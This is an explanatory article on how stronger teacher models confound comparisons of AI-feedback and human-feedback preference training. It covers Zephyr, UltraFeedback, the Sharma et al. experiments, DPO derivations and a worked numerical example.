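# Stronger-teacher confounds in comparisons of AI feedback and human feedback

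## The comparison and what can distort it

The stronger-teacher confound makes it hard to tell why language models improve when trained with AI feedback. Developers commonly train a chat model first on example answers and then on preferences, which are judgments about which of two answers to a prompt is better. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the preferences and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when another language model does, though RLAIF is also used loosely for methods without reinforcement learning. Several open models of 2023 improved after a round of training on AI preferences, and their developers credited the preference training. But the model that supplied the preferences was often stronger than the model that had written the example answers. In those cases, the second round changed both the training method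 and the quality of the source, and either change could explain the improvement.

### Two stages of training

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this objective is different from following a user's instructions. The two stages after pre-training are meant to close that gap.

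Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model, called the student, to reproduce example answers. For instance, a prompt might describe a startup that spends $8,000 on software development in its first year and half as much in its second, and ask for the total. The example answer might be a short calculation that arrives at $12,000. Training adjusts the student so that each successive token of that answer becomes more probable. SFT doesn't evaluate whether the answer is good, so the student would have learned to answer $16,000 if the example had given that total.

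Preference training uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt that a person or a model has labeled as chosen and rejected. For example, the chosen answer might work through both years and reach $12,000, while the rejected one just states $16,000. Training on the pair makes the student more likely to give the chosen answer and less likely to give the rejected one.

The prompt comes from *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which describes a small open chat model of that name. Tunstall and colleagues gave the prompt to their student model after each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the student answered $16,000. After preference training, it worked through the two years and got $12,000. When asked next about a third year at half the second year's spending, the student answered $8,000 after the first stage and $2,000, the correct amount,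 after the second. It then gave the three-year total as $12,000, when the correct sum is $14,000. Tunstall and colleagues picked this prompt by hand to show the second stage at work, so it illustrates the process but doesn't measure its effect.

### What each stage minimises

A loss is a number that training pushes down. For supervised fine-tuning it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

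Here $x$ is the prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation, and $y$ is the example answer. $D$ is the dataset of these pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The student's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the student assigns to the whole answer $y$ given $x$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The minus sign makes the loss small when the example answers are probable.

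Preferences call for a model of how a judge chooses. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ (written $y_1 \succ y_2$) with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

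where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal scores split the judge's choices evenly. A lead of one point gives the better answer about 73% of them, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference matters: adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

Classic RLHF fits a reward model, a separate network that estimates $r$, by making the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula. It then trains the student by reinforcement learning to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate network is unnecessary. For any reward, the best student under that penalty is

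$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the supervised model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference, and what remains is a loss on the student itself. This is direct preference optimization (DPO):

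$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_p}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

with $D_p$ the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The term $s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the reward just derived, with the student put in place of $\pi^*$ and the shared last term dropped. It compares how probable an answer is now with how probable it was before preference training began. At the start the two models are identical, $s_\theta$ is zero for every answer, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose the student then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for Zephyr, the loss on that pair falls only to about 0.63, so the student can move a long way from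 its starting point before the loss becomes small. Training pushes hardest on the pairs that the student currently orders wrongly.

A preference pair contains two answers and a label for which one is preferred. The critic provides the label, but whoever wrote the answers determines their wording, and DPO raises the probability of the chosen wording much as supervised fine-tuning does.

### Teacher, critic and evaluator

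In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues distinguish three jobs a strong model can do in such an experiment. The teacher writes the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. The critic labels which of two answers is better, to supply training preferences. The evaluator judges the finished student, usually by comparing its answers with those of a fixed rival on a set of test prompts. The student's win rate is the share of prompts on which the evaluator prefers its answer.

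Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to do all three jobs in training InstructGPT, a version of the company's GPT-3 model. The contractors wrote example answers (the supervised set held about 13,000 prompts), ranked the models' outputs (about 33,000 prompts) and rated the final models. Because the same group ranked the training outputs and rated the final models, InstructGPT might only have learned to please its own graders. To check, Ouyang and colleagues brought in labelers who had produced none of the training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors did.

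AI feedback replaces the person in one or more of these jobs with a model and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. None of the losses above contains a term for who wrote or labelled an answer. A model can also replace people for only part of a job. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), which trained an assistant to avoid harm, a model guided by a short list of written principles supplied the preferences about harmfulness. Wolfe notes in the overview *RLAIF* that people still supplied the preferences about helpfulness. Strictly, "RLHF versus RLAIF" compares critics, and the comparison is fair only if the teacher, the answers being compared and the evaluator stay the same.

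### Confounds, and four ways in for a stronger model

A confound is a second difference between two experimental conditions that could explain the result credited to the first. For example, in 1930 researchers gave free milk to schoolchildren in Lanarkshire, Scotland, and measured their growth. *Student and the Lanarkshire milk experiment* describes the plan, which was to recruit about 20,000 children from 67 schools and give a quarter of them raw milk, a quarter pasteurised milk and the other half none. But each school received only one type of milk. If the children on raw milk had grown faster, the milk might have been the cause, or their schools might have had healthier pupils to begin with, and no school had both types to compare. More children would not have helped, since each of them would also have been in a school with only one type.

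The same study had a second confound. After a class was split roughly at random into milk drinkers and non-drinkers, school staff could "improve" the division, and according to *Statistical science* this made the experiment virtually uninterpretable. If a teacher moved thin children into the milk group, the two groups would differ in more than whether they drank milk.

In a preference-training experiment, the strength of the models that supply the data can confound a comparison of AI and human feedback. A stronger model can write the example answers, which the student model imitates, picking up its knowledge and style. It can write some of the answers that the critic ranks, in which case preference training also teaches the student to write more like it. It can supply the labels, which is the only one of these effects that claims about AI feedback are supposed to concern. It can also judge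 the results, and any bias toward its own style then raises the scores of students that have picked up that style. Comparing InstructGPT with Zephyr shows how much else can change along with the critic.

| Job | InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Zephyr (Tunstall and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Contractors | GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Answers being ranked | Mostly earlier versions of the student | Four models per prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 that includes GPT-4 |
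| Labels | Contractors | GPT-4 |
| Final judgment | Mainly contractors | GPT-4 |

### The open-model recipe of 2023

Zephyr became a well-known example of a training recipe that needs no human annotation. Tunstall and colleagues started with Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned it on the public dataset UltraChat, and then ran DPO on another public dataset, UltraFeedback. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both OpenAI models, but GPT-4 is newer and considerably stronger. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Tunstall and colleagues list GPT-3.5-turbo at 7.94 and GPT-4 at 8.99.

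*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced UltraChat, a set of about 1.5 million dialogues generated by connecting two copies of ChatGPT, one playing the user and the other the assistant. ChatGPT also proposed most of the topics and questions, and no human queries went into the set. Ding and colleagues call the source "ChatGPT Turbo"; Tunstall and colleagues identify it as GPT-3.5-turbo. A first student trained on the whole corpus picked up from it a habit of prefacing answers with remarks such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car, so Tunstall and colleagues filtered the data down to about 200,000 dialogues.

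Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the UltraFeedback dataset from 63,967 prompts. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from the small open Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, and collected an answer from each. GPT-4 then scored all four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues used the answer with the highest mean score as the chosen answer and a random one of the other three as the rejected answer.

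The student model learned to imitate GPT-3.5 and then learned from GPT-4's rankings of answers, some of which GPT-4 had written. *Zephyr* makes this easy to miss because it uses a single symbol, $\pi_T$, for both the teacher that writes the example answers and the teacher that scores the preferences, although these were different models in the experiments. Cui and colleagues used a similar setup. They took UltraLM-13B, a model trained on UltraChat, and applied reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted to UltraFeedback and several older preference sets. Its average win rate on three benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, as judged by GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues report that ShareGPT and Alpaca, two other popular sets of example answers, also came from the GPT-3.5 generation of models.

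Tunstall and colleagues compared four versions of Zephyr to see how much the preference stage contributed to its performance. Supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat alone scored 6.64 on MT-Bench and won 85.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with that of an older OpenAI model. Adding one pass of DPO brought the scores to 7.00 and 86.1%. They describe this as a large increase on both tests, but the AlpacaEval gain is less than half a point, with an uncertainty of about 1.2 points on each figure. The released model, which had three passes of DPO, scored 7.34 and 90.6%. DPO without any supervised stage scored only 4.76 and 30.8%, which means that a successful preference-trained student of this kind has also learned from a teacher at some stage.

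In the remaining version, Tunstall and colleagues followed the UltraChat stage with another round of plain imitation, this time on the top-ranked answers in UltraFeedback. The scores fell to 6.19 and 78.5%, worse than DPO on the same data. This result doesn't show that preference training beats imitating GPT-4, because each top-ranked answer was only the best of four from a random draw. The student was therefore copying models of very different strength rather than GPT-4. When Sharma and colleagues trained a student to imitate GPT-4's own answers from the start, most of the apparent benefit of AI preferences disappeared.

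### What a reported gain is evidence of

If preference training itself produced the gain, a developer with access to a strong model should use it to rank answers. If the stronger source produced the gain, the developer could collect example answers from that model and might not need the rankings.

Comparisons with human feedback have the same problem. Tunstall and colleagues present Zephyr as surpassing Llama 2-Chat 70B, then the best open model trained on human preferences, because it scored 7.34 against 6.86 on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, the larger model scored higher, 92.7% to 90.6%. The two models differ in the source of their labels, but also in base model, in the source of their example answers, and in size by a factor of ten. The MT-Bench result therefore cannot show that GPT-4's labels are better than people's. Testing that requires human and AI labels on the same answers.

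One motive for *Constitutional AI* is to use AI systems to help supervise other AIs as some capabilities reach or exceed the human level. A gain that appears only when the critic is much stronger than the teacher is evidence that AI feedback can help a model catch up with an existing stronger one. It is much weaker evidence that AI feedback can improve a model when no stronger one is available to learn from.

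## Strong models as authors of the supervised training data

If a stronger source explains the gains credited to AI preferences, a student trained only to copy that source should do about as well. Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute tested this in a February 2024 preprint, and NeurIPS accepted a longer version later that year.

### Same prompts, different teachers

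Sharma and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and varied the teacher, the model that answered them. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Keeping only conversations with a single question and answer left about 46,000 prompts, each with an answer from GPT-3.5. They then collected answers to the same prompts from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Of the three models, only GPT-4 and Claude also acted as critics.

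The students were open base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. In the imitation-only condition, each student trained on the teacher's answers to all of the prompts. In the preference-training condition, each student trained on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts, about 4,600, and then trained with DPO on preference pairs for the other 90%.

DPO works badly without a supervised stage, as Zephyr's scores showed, but a long supervised stage would have left few prompts for DPO. Sharma and colleagues chose to use 10% of the prompts for the supervised stage after training Llama 7B on growing amounts of supervised data. Its win rate rose quickly at first and then barely moved, so the first tenth of the example answers gave the student most of the benefit of imitating them all. They show this curve only for Llama 7B, which was the least typical student in the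 study.

Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student after supervised training, and the critic picked the better one. Usually, both answers come from the student. Sharma and colleagues included the teacher's answer because they found that it produced better models, and they wanted to give preference training the most favourable conditions they could.

The test was AlpacaEval, which compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The same model, with the same instructions, served as both critic and evaluator. This should help preference training, because the student is trained on judgments from the model that later scores it.

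The conditions with GPT-4 as the strong model were as follows. Sharma and colleagues ran a parallel set with Claude in its place.

| Condition | Teacher | Prompts for supervised fine-tuning | Critic | Prompts for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the weaker model | GPT-3.5 | 100% | None | None |
| Weaker teacher, stronger critic | GPT-3.5 | 10% | GPT-4 | 90% |
| Imitation of the stronger model | GPT-4 | 100% | None | None |
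| Same model as teacher and critic | GPT-4 | 10% | GPT-4 | 90% |

### The gain disappears when the critic also teaches

When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, DPO on labels from GPT-4 or Claude could raise the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 on all the prompts. The exception was Llama 7B, which gained much less from GPT-4's labels.

Sharma and colleagues show most win rates only in bar charts, but they give a few as numbers. After supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers and DPO on GPT-4's labels, Mistral 7B won 71.1% of its comparisons and Llama 7B won 45.0%. They also report that DPO raised Mistral 7B's win rate by 14.43 points over the supervised model it started from. If both Mistral figures describe the same run, the supervised model won about 57%.

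In this condition, GPT-3.5 and the student, Mistral 7B, wrote the training answers, and GPT-4 only chose between them. Those choices alone were enough to lift Mistral 7B well above the level it had reached by learning from GPT-3.5, so a weaker student can learn from a stronger model through preference training. Part of the gain may come from learning GPT-4's particular preferences, since GPT-4 also judged the test.

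A fair comparison for preference training with a GPT-4 critic is a student that imitates GPT-4's own answers. When Sharma and colleagues trained that student, it matched or beat the student with a GPT-3.5 teacher and a GPT-4 critic on every base model. Imitation also matched or beat preference training when Claude was both teacher and critic. Sharma and colleagues note that one would expect preference training to do better on a test based on preferences.

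Sharma and colleagues tested whether preference training still helps after a student has learned from a strong model's answers. They trained students on GPT-4's answers to 10% of the prompts, paired GPT-4's answers with each student's on the other 90%, and had GPT-4 label the pairs. The supervised stage alone produced a much better model than it had with GPT-3.5's answers. But the full pipeline, which added training on the labeled pairs, scored about the same as imitating GPT-4 on all the prompts, or slightly worse. Llama 7B, with Claude as teacher and critic, did worse after the full pipeline than after imitation alone.

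Sharma and colleagues concluded from this pattern that preference training clearly beats supervised fine-tuning only when the critic is more capable than the teacher and the base model is strong enough to benefit. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later found a similar dependence on the base model in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Supervised fine-tuning did better on weaker models, while reinforcement learning gained more as the models got stronger. The paper's explanation is that a weak model rarely produces a good answer, so reinforcement learning has little to reward. This can't fully explain the Llama 7B result, because Sharma and colleagues put a teacher's answer in every pair.

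### The same test with reinforcement learning

DPO skips the reinforcement learning in classic RLHF, and its results might not carry over to methods that use it. The conference version therefore includes an appendix that uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. Sharma and colleagues used only Mistral 7B, with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the critic.

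They began with the supervised model from the DPO experiment and trained a reward model on the same preference pairs. The reward model matched GPT-4's label on 84.18% of 512 held-out pairs. They then ran PPO against this reward model, with the usual penalty for drift. To save computation, they used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones.

They tried five combinations of learning rate and penalty strength. Compared with the supervised model, the win rate changed by −0.9, 1.8, 2.3, 2.5 and 3.4 points. The best of these is less than a quarter of DPO's gain of 14.43 points.

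Sharma and colleagues then write, ambiguously, that the PPO gain is "substantially less (≈ 20 points)" than what supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers achieves. This could mean that the GPT-4-taught student finished about 20 points ahead of the PPO student, which would put it about 23 points above the common starting point and 9 above the DPO student. It could also mean that the GPT-4-taught student gained about 20 points over the starting point, which would put it between 5 and 6 points above the DPO student. On either reading, imitating GPT-4 beat both kinds of preference training.

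The PPO result in the appendix is weak evidence. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the small gain reflects their limited computing budget, and a larger comparison supports them. *Disentangling Best Practices for Learning from Preference Feedback* reports that PPO outperforms DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. If a well-resourced PPO run does at least as well as DPO, a run that achieves less than a quarter of DPO's gain mostly reflects its small computing budget. The PPO result doesn't contradict the main finding, but the case for that finding rests on the DPO experiments.

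### How much the design can establish

The comparison holds the base model, training prompts, test prompts and evaluator constant, which removes several confounds present in the comparison between Zephyr and Llama 2-Chat. Several other features of the design could still have affected the outcome.

Sharma and colleagues tuned supervised fine-tuning more than DPO. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried three learning rates and generally trained for nine epochs (passes through the data), checking the model every three epochs and keeping the best version. For DPO, they used one learning rate and one penalty strength ($\beta = 0.05$) for every base model and chose only among the versions after each of three epochs. The supervised runs thus had nine chances to produce a good score, compared with three for each DPO run. The DPO students started from the best supervised version, so they shared some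 of that advantage. But a setting that suits Mistral 7B may not suit a student that has already learned from GPT-4, and better-tuned DPO might have shown a gain for that student. Sharma and colleagues don't state which prompts they used to pick the best version. If they used the 805 test prompts, the extra chances would also have raised the supervised scores slightly by luck.

They cut every prompt to at most 256 tokens, and the prompt and answer together to at most 512. A prompt at the limit left room for an answer of 256 tokens, or fewer than 200 English words. The effect on the comparison is hard to predict. If much of GPT-4's advantage lies in long, thorough answers, the students that imitated GPT-4 missed some of it, and their lead would be larger without the limits. But the limits may also have removed differences that a critic could have taught through preferences. The findings apply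 to fairly short answers to single questions and may not hold for long documents, extended conversations or multi-step tasks.

All the training prompts came from ShareGPT, so they reflect what early ChatGPT users asked and chose to post. The choice of data source can matter as much as the choice of teacher, as *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) later showed for mathematical reasoning. Students trained on 31,600 examples from the single best source scored 40.83% on a 2024 mathematics contest, while students trained on the same number from a mixture of the ten best sources scored 30.42%. The balance between imitation and preferences could therefore differ on prompts from other sources.

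The two reported win rates have standard errors of 1.60 points for Mistral 7B and 1.76 for Llama 7B, almost exactly what the random choice of 805 test prompts would produce by itself. They don't include the variation from training the same student again, or from collecting a fresh set of answers from the teacher, which Sharma and colleagues say was too expensive to repeat. Two students with a true difference of 3 points could easily look equal on this test. The finding of "little to no benefit" from preference training with a GPT-4 teacher therefore rules out a repeat of the 14-point gain, but not a small gain.

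A student that already beats text-davinci-003 on most prompts has less room to improve its win rate, so a real improvement could look small. The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate of this effect. Going from 57% to 71% means raising the student's hidden score by about 0.63 relative to text-davinci-003's. A student that learned from GPT-4 would start at about 77% or 80%, depending on how one reads the ambiguous sentence in the appendix. The same increase would bring it to 86% or 88%, a gain of 8 or 9 points. The ceiling would therefore shrink a 14-point gain by about 40% but not eliminate it.

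GPT-3.5 never served as a critic. If preference training helps only when the critic is stronger than the teacher, GPT-3.5's labels should do little for a student that GPT-3.5 has taught. Using GPT-3.5 as both teacher and critic would have been a more demanding test of the hypothesis, because it removes the gap without also improving the example answers. Switching the teacher from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 closed the gap between teacher and critic but also made the starting student much better, and a better student may be harder to improve by any method. These experiments can't separate the two explanations, though a developer who only wants the best student for the money may not need to.

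In the condition with GPT-4 in both roles, GPT-4 also wrote one answer in every pair. That condition tests preference training as a way of steering the student toward GPT-4's text. It doesn't test what GPT-4's judgments would add if the student had to improve on its own attempts. No condition used human labels, so the study compares ways of using a strong AI model and can't rank AI feedback against human feedback.

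### "Virtually entirely" and the limited claim

The abstract makes the strongest version of the claim, attributing the improvements from the preference stage "virtually entirely" to using a weaker model as teacher than as critic. This wording appears in both the February 2024 preprint and the conference version.

The rest of the text is more cautious. The introduction attributes the improvement "partly" to GPT-3.5's weakness as a teacher, and the recommendations state that the gains "might be partially attributed" to the mismatch. In the closing discussion, Sharma and colleagues say they are making only the limited claim that replacing humans with AI in a procedure designed for human feedback "might lead to sub-optimal outcomes" in performance and cost.

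People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write one. A language model may need more compute to choose, since the critic has to read the prompt and both answers, while a teacher reads only the prompt and writes one answer. The student must also generate the pairs of answers before the critic can label them. If imitation works equally well, preference training uses more compute for the same result.

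They still expect AI feedback to be promising where the pairs include good enough answers and the labels are accurate. They also suggest that it could be a cheap way to instil safe behaviour, though their experiments didn't measure safety. They warn against extending the result to human feedback.

The experiments support a claim between the two versions. For short instruction-following answers, students that imitated GPT-4 matched the full gain from preference training, and on Mistral 7B they exceeded it. "Virtually entirely" is therefore accurate for what Sharma and colleagues tested. The gain was still real, though the phrase could suggest otherwise. GPT-4's labels did improve students that had learned from GPT-3.5, and a developer with only weak example answers and a strong critic would still benefit from such labels. The finding undermines the inference that preference training is a better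 way to use GPT-4 than imitation.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in general. If supervised fine-tuning uses poor examples while reinforcement learning uses extra candidate answers, researchers may attribute to the reward what the candidates contributed.

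### Three teachers in a reasoning experiment

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the full Sharma design, so support for it has to come from studies that each tested one part. The most basic part is the premise that a stronger teacher produces a stronger student, all else being equal. Su and colleagues at Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company, tested this premise while developing Klear-Reasoner, an 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and programming.

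A fixed set of prompts from a public dataset of reasoning problems was given to three openly available reasoning models: QwQ-32B, the January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-0120) and the May 2025 version (R1-0528). These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the student learned to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer. The student was tested on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved.

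| Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench V5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 62.71 | 53.13 | 44.44 |
| R1-0120 | 67.71 | 50.00 | 50.90 |
| R1-0528 | 73.54 | 64.58 | 53.05 |

Changing the teacher from QwQ-32B to R1-0528 raised the student's score by 8.6 to 11.5 points. The students in the table came from an earlier stage of the project than the released model.

This experiment avoids a weakness in the Sharma study, where GPT-4 was the evaluator and may have favoured students that write like it. Contest problems are scored against known answers and programs against tests, so this bias cannot affect the scores. The advantage of a strong teacher is therefore not due only to evaluator bias.

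Su and colleagues conclude that teacher quality is a bottleneck in distillation and that QwQ-32B gave the weakest results. The table only partly supports this. On AIME 2025, the student trained on QwQ-32B's outputs beat the one trained on R1-0120's by about 3 points. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and the reversal may be noise. R1-0528's student has a large lead on both mathematics tests, but it leads R1-0120's student by only 2 points on LiveCodeBench. The safest reading is that R1-0528 was clearly the best of the three teachers and that the order of the other two is uncertain.

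Another of their experiments tested whether example answers need to be correct. Using a different dataset that marks which worked answers are correct, they trained some students on correct answers only and others on a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. On easy problems, the correct-only students scored 45.00% on AIME 2024, against 40.22% for the students with the mixture. On hard problems, the students with the mixture scored slightly higher, 47.29% against 45.63%, though that difference amounts to half a contest problem. If the result on hard problems holds up, students can learn from a strong model's reasoning even when its final answer is wrong, and the share of correct answers doesn't fully measure a teacher's value.

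### Where preferences add to imitation, and where they don't

The more contentious part of the Sharma result is that training on preferences adds little once a model has learned to imitate good responses. Studies of agents, language models that take a series of actions to complete a task, give this claim some support.

*Better than Your Teacher* (2024) describes a method in which an AI teacher with access to extra information corrects a student's actions. The student can learn by imitating the corrections (supervised fine-tuning) or by treating each one as the preferred option in a pair (DPO). On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text form, the starting model completed 65.7% of the tasks. DPO raised this to 71.6% and 70.9% at two penalty strengths, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 91.0%. KTO, which learns from individual answers marked as good or bad, reached 88.1%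 when set to ignore the bad ones, a setting that makes it behave much like imitation. The paper suggests that imitation makes fuller use of the corrections because it treats the corrected action as better than every alternative.

In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025), DPO again improved a supervised student only marginally in experiments on mathematics and search tasks. But reinforcement learning that rewarded the student for completing the task produced large gains on all four benchmarks with the same underlying data. This may be because a strong teacher's preferences mostly repeat information already in its answers, whereas task outcomes can give the student new information.

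The final version of Klear-Reasoner shows the same pattern. Su and colleagues first trained it on answers from R1-0528, the best of their three teachers, and then used reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers and for programs that passed their tests. With the same limit on the length of its reasoning, its score rose from 75.6% to 83.2% on AIME 2024, from 70.1% to 75.6% on AIME 2025, and from 58.5% to 61.6% on LiveCodeBench V5. A later training stage can therefore still improve a model trained on a strong teacher's answers. The Sharma finding concerns later stages that rely only on the judgment of the model that taught the student.

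The clearest counterexample involving DPO comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models. The developers started with a student that had already finished its supervised stage and a set of preference pairs. A model with 32 billion parameters generated the chosen answers, and a much weaker model with 0.6 billion generated the rejected ones. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered the student's score on every test, while DPO on the full pairs produced large gains in mathematics and programming. After a later stage of reinforcement learning, the student trained with DPO still outperformed one that had skipped it.

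This result counts against any general rule that preference training adds nothing after imitation of strong models. It counts less against the narrower claim about AI judgments, because the contrast in the Olmo 3 pairs came from the difference in strength between the models that wrote the answers. The benefit shows that a model can learn from pairs of answers written by two well-chosen models, but it is little evidence about the value of a strong critic's labels.

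*RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports a different kind of exception, in which AI feedback improved on a supervised baseline even when the labelling model was the same size as the student. This can fit the idea that gains depend on a stronger critic, because Sharma and colleagues compare the critic with the teacher. A critic no larger than the student can still be better than whatever source supplied the example answers.

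## Why copying a strong model can beat learning from its judgments

Students that imitated GPT-4 did at least as well as students that learned from its preferences, even though GPT-4 was also the evaluator. This may be because an example answer can contain something the student would never have written. A preference label only marks which of two existing answers is better, so it mainly changes how often the student gives answers it could already give.

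### Preferences reweight the student's own answers

The derivation of DPO gave a formula for the best student that preference training can produce. For a single prompt, with the scaling constant written out, it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_s(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_s(y')\, e^{\,r(y')/\beta}}$$

Here $\pi_s(y)$ is the probability that the student gives answer $y$ after the supervised stage. As before, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty strength.

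Training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward lead of 0.1 over another answer multiplies the odds against that answer by about 2.7, and a lead of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148. Because these factors act on the starting probability, an answer that starts at one in a billion will still almost never appear, even after a 148-fold increase in its odds.

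The penalty creates this dependence on the starting point. Preference training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student has moved:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_s(y)}$$

A student that moved all its probability onto a single answer $y$ would incur a penalty of $\beta \log(1/\pi_s(y))$, so the penalty is larger for rarer answers.

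When a student learns by imitation rather than from judgments, its target is the teacher's own probabilities. The supervised loss is lowest when the student matches them, whatever probabilities it started with. The starting probabilities affect only how much training the student needs to get there.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with rewards of 0.4 (poor), 0.5 (fair) and 0.9 (good). The teacher gives the fair answer half the time and the good answer half the time, so the teacher and a student that imitates it perfectly both earn 0.70 on average.

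Suppose two students both give the poor answer 70% of the time. The narrow student gives the good answer 0.01% of the time, and the broad student gives it 2% of the time. The table shows what preference training with $\beta = 0.1$ does to each.

| Answer | Reward | Multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ | Narrow student, before | Narrow student, after | Broad student, before | Broad student, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
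| Poor | 0.4 | 55 | 0.7 | 0.457 | 0.7 | 0.158 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 148 | 0.2999 | 0.533 | 0.28 | 0.172 |
| Good | 0.9 | 8,103 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.670 |
| Average reward | | | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Both students start with almost the same average reward. The narrow student becomes nearly 100 times more likely to give the good answer but still gives it only 1% of the time, so most of its small gain comes from replacing poor answers with fair ones. Its final average reward is far below the 0.70 it would have reached by imitating the teacher. The broad student gives the good answer two-thirds of the time and earns a higher average reward than the teacher, because it learns to avoid the fair answers that an imitator would copy.

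The penalty accounts for the difference. If the narrow student always gave the good answer, its reward would rise by 0.47, but its penalty would be 0.92. If the broad student did the same, its reward would rise by 0.46 and its penalty would be 0.39. For preference training to match imitation, a student that gives the poor answer 70% of the time would need to start out giving the good answer about 1.2% of the time, or once in 80 attempts.

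### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that the reward is exactly right for every answer, that training finds the best possible student under the penalty, and that imitation reproduces the teacher perfectly.

The assumption of a perfect reward favours preference training. In practice, the reward is learned from labels on sampled answers. If the narrow student wrote both answers in each pair, the good answer would appear in about one pair in 5,000. After 1,000 labelled pairs for this one prompt, there would still be an 82% chance that none of them contained the good answer. In that case, the critic would have to estimate the good answer's reward from the rewards of other answers.

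Assuming a perfect reward also makes the penalty seem easier to relax than it is. If $\beta$ fell to 0.04, the narrow student would reach 0.84 and beat the teacher. Sharma and colleagues point out that lowering $\beta$ helps in theory, but that errors in a learned reward limit how far it can be lowered. A lower $\beta$ multiplies the probability of a rare good answer by more, but it would do the same for a rare bad answer that the reward model had overrated.

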